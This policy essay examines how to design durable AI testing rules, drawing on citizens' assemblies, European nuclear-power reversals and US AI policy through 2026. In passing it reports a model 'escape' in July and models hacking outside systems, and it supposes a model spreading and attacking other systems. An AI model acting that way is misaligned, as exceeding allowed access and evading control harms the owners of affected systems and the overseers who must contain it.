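Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held its assembly after criminals filled social media with ads in which AI-made copies of celebrities recommended fake investments. Four months later, the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to disclose who paid for an ad and whether it uses AI to imitate someone. The assembly was useful because the ministry needed an answer and could act on it. But hardly anyone defends fraud, so the high level of agreement is weak evidence of what would happen when enthusiasts and rejecters discuss the testing rule.

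Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran Meta's forum in October 2023 and published the results the following April. Meta sells the products under discussion and helped to choose the questions, so a rejecter might suspect that the agenda produced the warmer opinions. The recruits in Britain had become less favourable to AI. A government that organises a discussion hoping to make AI more popular may make it less popular, so it should hold one only if it can accept either result.

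Discussion might narrow a division where leaflets don't. In 2019, Stanford researchers brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them sharply. In the conversation about Coppock's book, Sides says that information and discussion at this event changed attitudes and reduced some of the hostility between parties, but that it would be hard to repeat on a large scale. Participants may leave with a better opinion of each other without any effect on the millions of voters who didn't attend. If the government published the assembly's reasons, they would help the testing rule more than a change of mood among the assembly's members would.

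### When the decision is already made

Britain's next big consultation on a disputed technology, nuclear power, went worse. In 2003 the government had promised "the fullest public consultation" before any decision to build new nuclear power stations. It consulted for 12 weeks in 2006 and then announced its support for them. Greenpeace sued, and in February 2007 the High Court ruled that the consultation was seriously flawed, partly because the government had given people too little information about costs and waste. Tony Blair, the prime minister, said the ruling would change the consultation but not the policy.

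The government consulted again that year. Greenpeace and other environmental groups walked out, calling the consultation material one-sided. In January 2008 ministers approved new reactors. The second consultation may have been better than the first, but its critics had heard the prime minister say that the answer would be the same.

Consulting people on a decision that has already been made does more damage than announcing it honestly. It wastes their time and teaches them that taking part is pointless, which makes them harder to recruit for the next assembly. It also gives rejecters, many of whom already distrust the people behind AI, a real example of a sham consultation to tell others about. If ministers have decided that frontier models must pass tests, they should say so, explain why, and consult only on what is still undecided.

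### A procedure for the testing rule

1. Find a question that is still open. An assembly could decide what should happen when a model fails, for example, or how much testers should publish. The government should list what it has already settled and who settled it. Rejecters can fairly complain that this keeps a ban off the agenda, so members who want one should be able to publish a minority report.

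2. Select members by lottery and check their attitudes. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, matched its members to the population by how worried they were about climate change as well as by age and education. With AI, strong enthusiasts are so rare that matching isn't enough. An assembly of 100 that mirrored the ABC poll would contain 17 people who call AI extremely bad and two who call it extremely good, so at least eight of its ten tables would have no strong enthusiast. The organisers could recruit eight more and count each of the ten votes as a fifth of a vote, which keeps the totals representative.

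3. Make it possible for refusers to come. A lottery only chooses whom to invite, and people who expect a sham will decline. Members need pay, childcare and travel costs. Stanford's online platform uses software to manage the discussion, so people who won't talk through an automated system should get a human moderator. Enthusiasts and rejecters should each choose some of the witnesses and check the briefing papers before members see them.

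4. Survey members before and after, along with similar people who did not attend. Without that comparison group, a government can't tell whether the discussion changed opinions or an AI accident in the news did. Members should also vote in private, since a lone enthusiast may not want to raise a hand at a table of opponents.

5. Promise a reply, with a date and the name of the minister who will give it. The minister should answer each recommendation publicly and explain every refusal. A promise to accept everything is riskier. President Emmanuel Macron told a French citizens' convention on climate that he would pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected some and watered down others. Its members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. An elected legislature should keep the final decision, because 100 people chosen by lottery cannot be voted out if the rule fails.

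## Making rules that survive accidents and changes of government

A new government that dislikes a testing rule can repeal it in a week, even if the rule took years of consultation to write. The risk is greater in a divided country, because both sides may prefer to wait rather than compromise. Rejecters expect an accident to prove them right, and enthusiasts expect the next election to bring in a government that agrees with them.

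Suppose each side values complete victory at 100, defeat at 0 and a compromise at 55. Rejecters think there is a 60 percent chance that an accident will lead to their victory, so waiting is worth 60 to them. Enthusiasts think they have the same chance of winning through the next election. Both turn down the compromise, although they cannot both be right, since the two chances add up to 120 percent. Whichever side wins, the losers plan to abolish its rule at the next opportunity.

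### Nuclear power since 1978

Several European countries have made and unmade national decisions on nuclear power.

| Decision | Major accident just before? | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Austria rejects its first plant, 1978 | No | Voters, by 50.5 to 49.5 percent |
| Sweden votes to phase out reactors, 1980 | Three Mile Island, a year earlier | Voters, choosing among three kinds of phase-out |
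| Germany agrees to exit, 2000 | No | Social Democrats and Greens |
| Belgium passes an exit law, 2003 | No | A coalition that included the Greens |
| Germany delays its exit, 2010 | No | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats |
| Germany restores its exit, 2011 | Fukushima, three months earlier | The same coalition, with most of the opposition |
| Belgium repeals its exit law, 2025 | No | A new coalition without the Greens |

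Austria had already built a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf when it held a referendum in 1978 on whether to open it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who liked nuclear power a reason to vote against it. He lost by fewer than 30,000 votes, stayed in office and won the next election. The plant never opened. Parliament banned nuclear power that December and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999.

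Sweden's vote was less decisive than it looked. None of the three options would have kept reactors indefinitely. Two of them, which together won 58 percent, let the country finish building twelve reactors before closing any. The third, which won almost 39 percent, would have stopped the expansion and closed the existing reactors within ten years. Parliament set 2010 as the end date, but the first reactor did not close until 1999. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow replacements at existing sites, and Swedish governments have since moved further towards building new reactors.

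Germany's nuclear phase-out agreement of 2000 gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce before it closed, which would have ended nuclear power in the early 2020s. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in late 2010. Three days after the Fukushima accident began, Merkel suspended the extension. Eight reactors closed for good that year, and parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

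That crisis also changed Belgian policy. The government decided in 2022 to keep two reactors running for another ten years, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the exit law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Three other reactors still closed that year. Their operator had planned for the closures for years, so it had not ordered the fuel or made the safety upgrades needed to keep them running, and it could not do either quickly once the policy changed.

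Two Asian reversals were also partial. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, 74 percent of voters in a referendum backed restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2026, the company that owns the wrecked Fukushima plant restarted a reactor elsewhere in Japan, the first it had restarted since the disaster.

### How much the accidents explain

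Only two of the seven European decisions in the table came soon after a major accident. The other five followed a close referendum or coalition bargaining. Even in the two exceptions, the political dispute began before the accident. Sweden's government collapsed over nuclear power in 1978, before Three Mile Island. Two weeks before Fukushima, five German states asked the constitutional court to overturn the 2010 extension.

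Comparing countries helps isolate the effect of Fukushima, since people everywhere saw the same pictures. A WIN-Gallup poll in 47 countries found that support for nuclear power fell from 57 to 49 percent. Yet Britain kept its plans for new reactors, while 94 percent of Italian voters rejected a nuclear revival in a referendum three months after the accident. In Germany, a large anti-nuclear movement and a strong Green party were ready to take advantage of the accident, and Chancellor Merkel faced an important state election 16 days after it, in which the Greens won the leadership of the state.

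The accident therefore mainly affected timing in Germany. The government closed eight reactors at once and returned the others to roughly the schedule that the Social Democrats and Greens had negotiated. Without the accident, the extension might have lasted for years, since Merkel remained chancellor until 2021. After an accident, politicians tend to adopt a policy that somebody has already prepared, which is a good reason to draft the testing rule before it is needed.

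### What Germany's exit cost

In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated what would have happened if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had kept running. They used hourly data on power plants to predict which ones would have produced less. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, with over 70 percent of it due to those deaths. That implies a value of at least

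0.7 × $12 billion / 1,100 = $7.6 million per death

Halving this value would cut the total by more than a third. The 2022 version gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

Defenders of the exit, such as the American energy analyst Amory Lovins, reply that renewable energy more than replaced the reactors. Between 2010 and 2019, Germany's annual nuclear output fell by about 65 terawatt-hours, while renewable output rose by more than 130 and coal output fell by about 90. Jarvis and his colleagues can accept these figures and still argue that coal output would have fallen faster if the reactors had stayed open.

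The disagreement is about why Germany built so much wind and solar power. The economists' comparison is fair if Germany would have built it anyway, but if the nuclear exit created the political support for renewables, part of their growth should count as a benefit of the exit. The estimate is most persuasive for the first years after 2011, when reactors closed faster than anyone could build replacements.

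### Why an event's political effect can differ from its harm

German politicians reacted to the radiation from the Fukushima plant, though the Japanese government has attributed only one death to it, while the tsunami killed about 18,000 people. In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a framework, the social amplification of risk, to explain such mismatches between harm and reaction.

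Most people learn about an event from others. Journalists, scientists, officials and campaigners each select some details and add an interpretation. People then respond to these accounts, for instance by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and their responses cause further effects, such as lost sales or distrust of similar technologies. At each stage, people can strengthen or weaken the signal from the event.

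In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open a radioactive source from an abandoned clinic. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated, but more than 100,000 queued for checks, and buyers elsewhere shunned the region's farm produce. By contrast, few people worry about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, although the US Environmental Protection Agency links it to about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year.

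An event has a larger effect when people see it as a sign of worse to come, which is more likely when the technology is dreaded and unfamiliar. Critics of the social amplification of risk framework, such as Arie Rip, objected that the term "amplification" treats the experts' estimate as the true signal and public concern as noise. The framework also explains past reactions better than it predicts new ones.

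The attack on Hugging Face was a serious warning about AI, but most people in Engagious's focus groups had never heard of it. By contrast, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills, changed federal policy within weeks. The announcement injured nobody, and officials acted on it without waiting for the public.

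### American AI policy since 2023

President Biden's main AI policy was a 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later.

Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), presents that revocation as an achievement. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the commerce secretary to deny some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. It also called for legislation to override such laws, with exceptions for child safety and some other subjects. The White House (2026) later proposed a legislative framework.

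The order did not itself cancel any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out, but it has had effects. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the Justice Department joined xAI's case, and Colorado agreed not to enforce its law against the company until the court had ruled on a request to block the law. States still kept legislating. *The 2026 AI & Tech Policy Review* (Niparko, 2026) cites a count of 1,539 AI bills introduced and 280 enacted in 2026.

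Federal policy then swung under the same administration. After Mythos, Trump ordered voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock considers this an improvised licensing system that relied on legal powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

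By September the government was relying on self-regulation. Trump called the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

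The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to these:

- By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. The controls are still relevant to the July escape, because the White House said they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

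### The bills before Congress

The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that members of both parties published in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

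The draft would also give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and let it license independent auditors. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposes it as written because its ban on state laws is so broad. He also doubts that it clearly requires developers to fix the problems auditors identify.

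A Senate draft goes further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block a model, and override state laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead the Senate, wants mandatory independent evaluation and a bipartisan joint committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026).

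Senator John Hickenlooper proposes a select committee partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). That may help his party more than it helps the testing rule. He expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even with 56 seats the rule would need four Republican votes, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

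### How easily a successor could undo each measure

| Measure | What would end it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | A new president's signature | Court rulings against state laws |
| White House Accord | A company's decision to stop complying | Safety teams and standards inside the companies |
| Great American AI Act, if passed | A new act of Congress, or weak enforcement | Trained officials and licensed auditors |
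| Senate draft, if passed | A new act of Congress, or a refusal to block any model | Court decisions on the duty of care |

The litigation task force is as fragile as the order behind it. A Department of Justice memo makes the attorney general or a designee its chair, so a new attorney general could give it nothing to do. The Accord is weaker still, because it could end without a change of government.

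### Devices that make a rule last

Passing a statute is the most obvious protection. Suppose that each presidential election has a one in two chance of bringing in an opponent of the testing rule, who would revoke an executive order at once. The order's chance of surviving three elections is

0.5³ = 12.5%

Opponents of a statute need the presidency and enough votes in both houses. If one election in ten gives them all of this, the statute's chance is

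0.9³ = 73%

These probabilities are invented, and a hostile president can deny a law funding without repealing it. But the obstacles that make a statute hard to pass also make it hard to repeal.

An independent agency can keep expertise in place when governments change. Bullock argues that the federal government should start building that expertise now, because it cannot do so in days or months once a crisis begins. Congress can give an agency's leaders fixed terms and bar presidents from dismissing them without cause. But this protection is uncertain, since Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 despite such a law.

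Review dates make a rule easier to accept, but it matters whether the rule expires on that date. Under a sunset clause, a law lapses unless Congress renews it, so opponents can end it by delaying the renewal. Roll Call reports that political objections to a government cybersecurity agency have held up the long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. A mandatory review leaves the law in force while Congress considers changes. Lawmakers could require a yearly review of the testing rule and put a sunset clause only on the most disputed part, as the Great American AI Act does with its limits on states.

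Rules also last when people would lose something if they were repealed. In 2017, Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, but their bill to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act, which by then insured millions of people, failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. The political scientist Eric Patashnik found that American reforms tended to last when they changed what businesses and voters had invested in. A testing body could give enthusiasts one national test instead of several state ones, and give rejecters a public record of failures. If it also warned hospitals and water companies about security flaws it found, they would have a reason to defend it whatever they thought of AI.

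Having to pay compensation can also discourage governments from reversing policies. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion, mainly for investments and output they lost when it changed course. But the prospect of such payments also makes bad policies harder to reverse.

### The case against durability

A rule that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct. Bullock worries that Congress could lock in a framework suited to 2026 just as more capable models require a stricter one. Enthusiasts worry, conversely, that tests designed for today's fears will burden harmless models for decades.

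Technical thresholds age fastest. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After three years, a developer would need

10²⁶ / 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations

to match a model that was at the threshold, about one twenty-third as much. A law that fixed the number would miss that developer entirely.

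Congress could therefore write a statute that requires independent testing and grants the power to stop a release, but lets the agency update thresholds and methods. The statute would have to authorise these updates explicitly because, as Bullock notes, courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws.

Making a rule hard to repeal is also open to a democratic objection, because voters who elect a government to abolish the rule are entitled to see it try. Constitutional bans like Austria's go too far for a technology that changes this quickly. An ordinary statute seems a fair compromise, since a lasting majority can repeal it but a month of public anger is usually not enough to overturn it.

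### After a serious incident

Suppose that in March 2028, AI software that manages a hospital chain's drug orders starts sending wrong doses, and 60 patients die. The software runs on a frontier model that passed its tests a year earlier. Within a day, some politicians demand a ban on advanced AI, while others deny that AI was responsible and blame a contractor's faulty update.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reports that Senator Sanders already wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails, so there would be public support for some response to an accident.

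| Time | Without a plan | With a plan agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The developer and the hospitals control the records | The law requires both to preserve them and give investigators access |
| First week | The president improvises or does nothing | The agency suspends the model for drug orders everywhere, but not for other uses |
| First month | Each party promotes its own experts | Investigators publish the known facts, without naming a cause |
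| First year | A White House panel reports, and half the country ignores it | Investigators report the probable cause, with any dissent |

The body that investigates AI accidents could be modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. No more than three of the board's five members may belong to the same party, it is separate from the regulator that approves aircraft, and courts may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. AI investigators would also need access to companies' internal messages. Basu mentions a case the public learned about from journalists, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

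The investigation will change people's minds more if they trust it. Suppose enthusiasts see a 20 percent chance that the model caused the deaths, or odds of 1 to 4. If they believe the investigators are right 90 percent of the time, a finding against the model multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The new odds are 9 to 4, or 69 percent. If they see the panel as partisan and right only 55 percent of the time, the same finding raises their estimate to just 23 percent. For rejecters who start at 80 percent, a trusted finding that clears the model would lower their estimate to 31 percent, and a distrusted one only to 77 percent.

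The plan should also specify what happens after each possible finding. If the model chose the wrong doses, it stays out of drug ordering, and testers re-examine similar models. If the contractor's update caused the error, the model can return, and regulators inspect how hospitals install updates. If investigators cannot determine the cause, a pharmacist has to approve every order until they do. Politicians can agree on these terms more easily before an incident, when neither side knows whose position the findings will support.

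Congress could still pass a ban, and some rejecters would want one whatever the investigators found. The cause might remain unclear, since a model may not repeat its behaviour when investigators test it. If a model were still spreading or attacking other systems, officials would have to act long before they understood the cause. The agency should therefore practise using its emergency powers, including suspensions, before it needs them, with sceptics from both parties watching.
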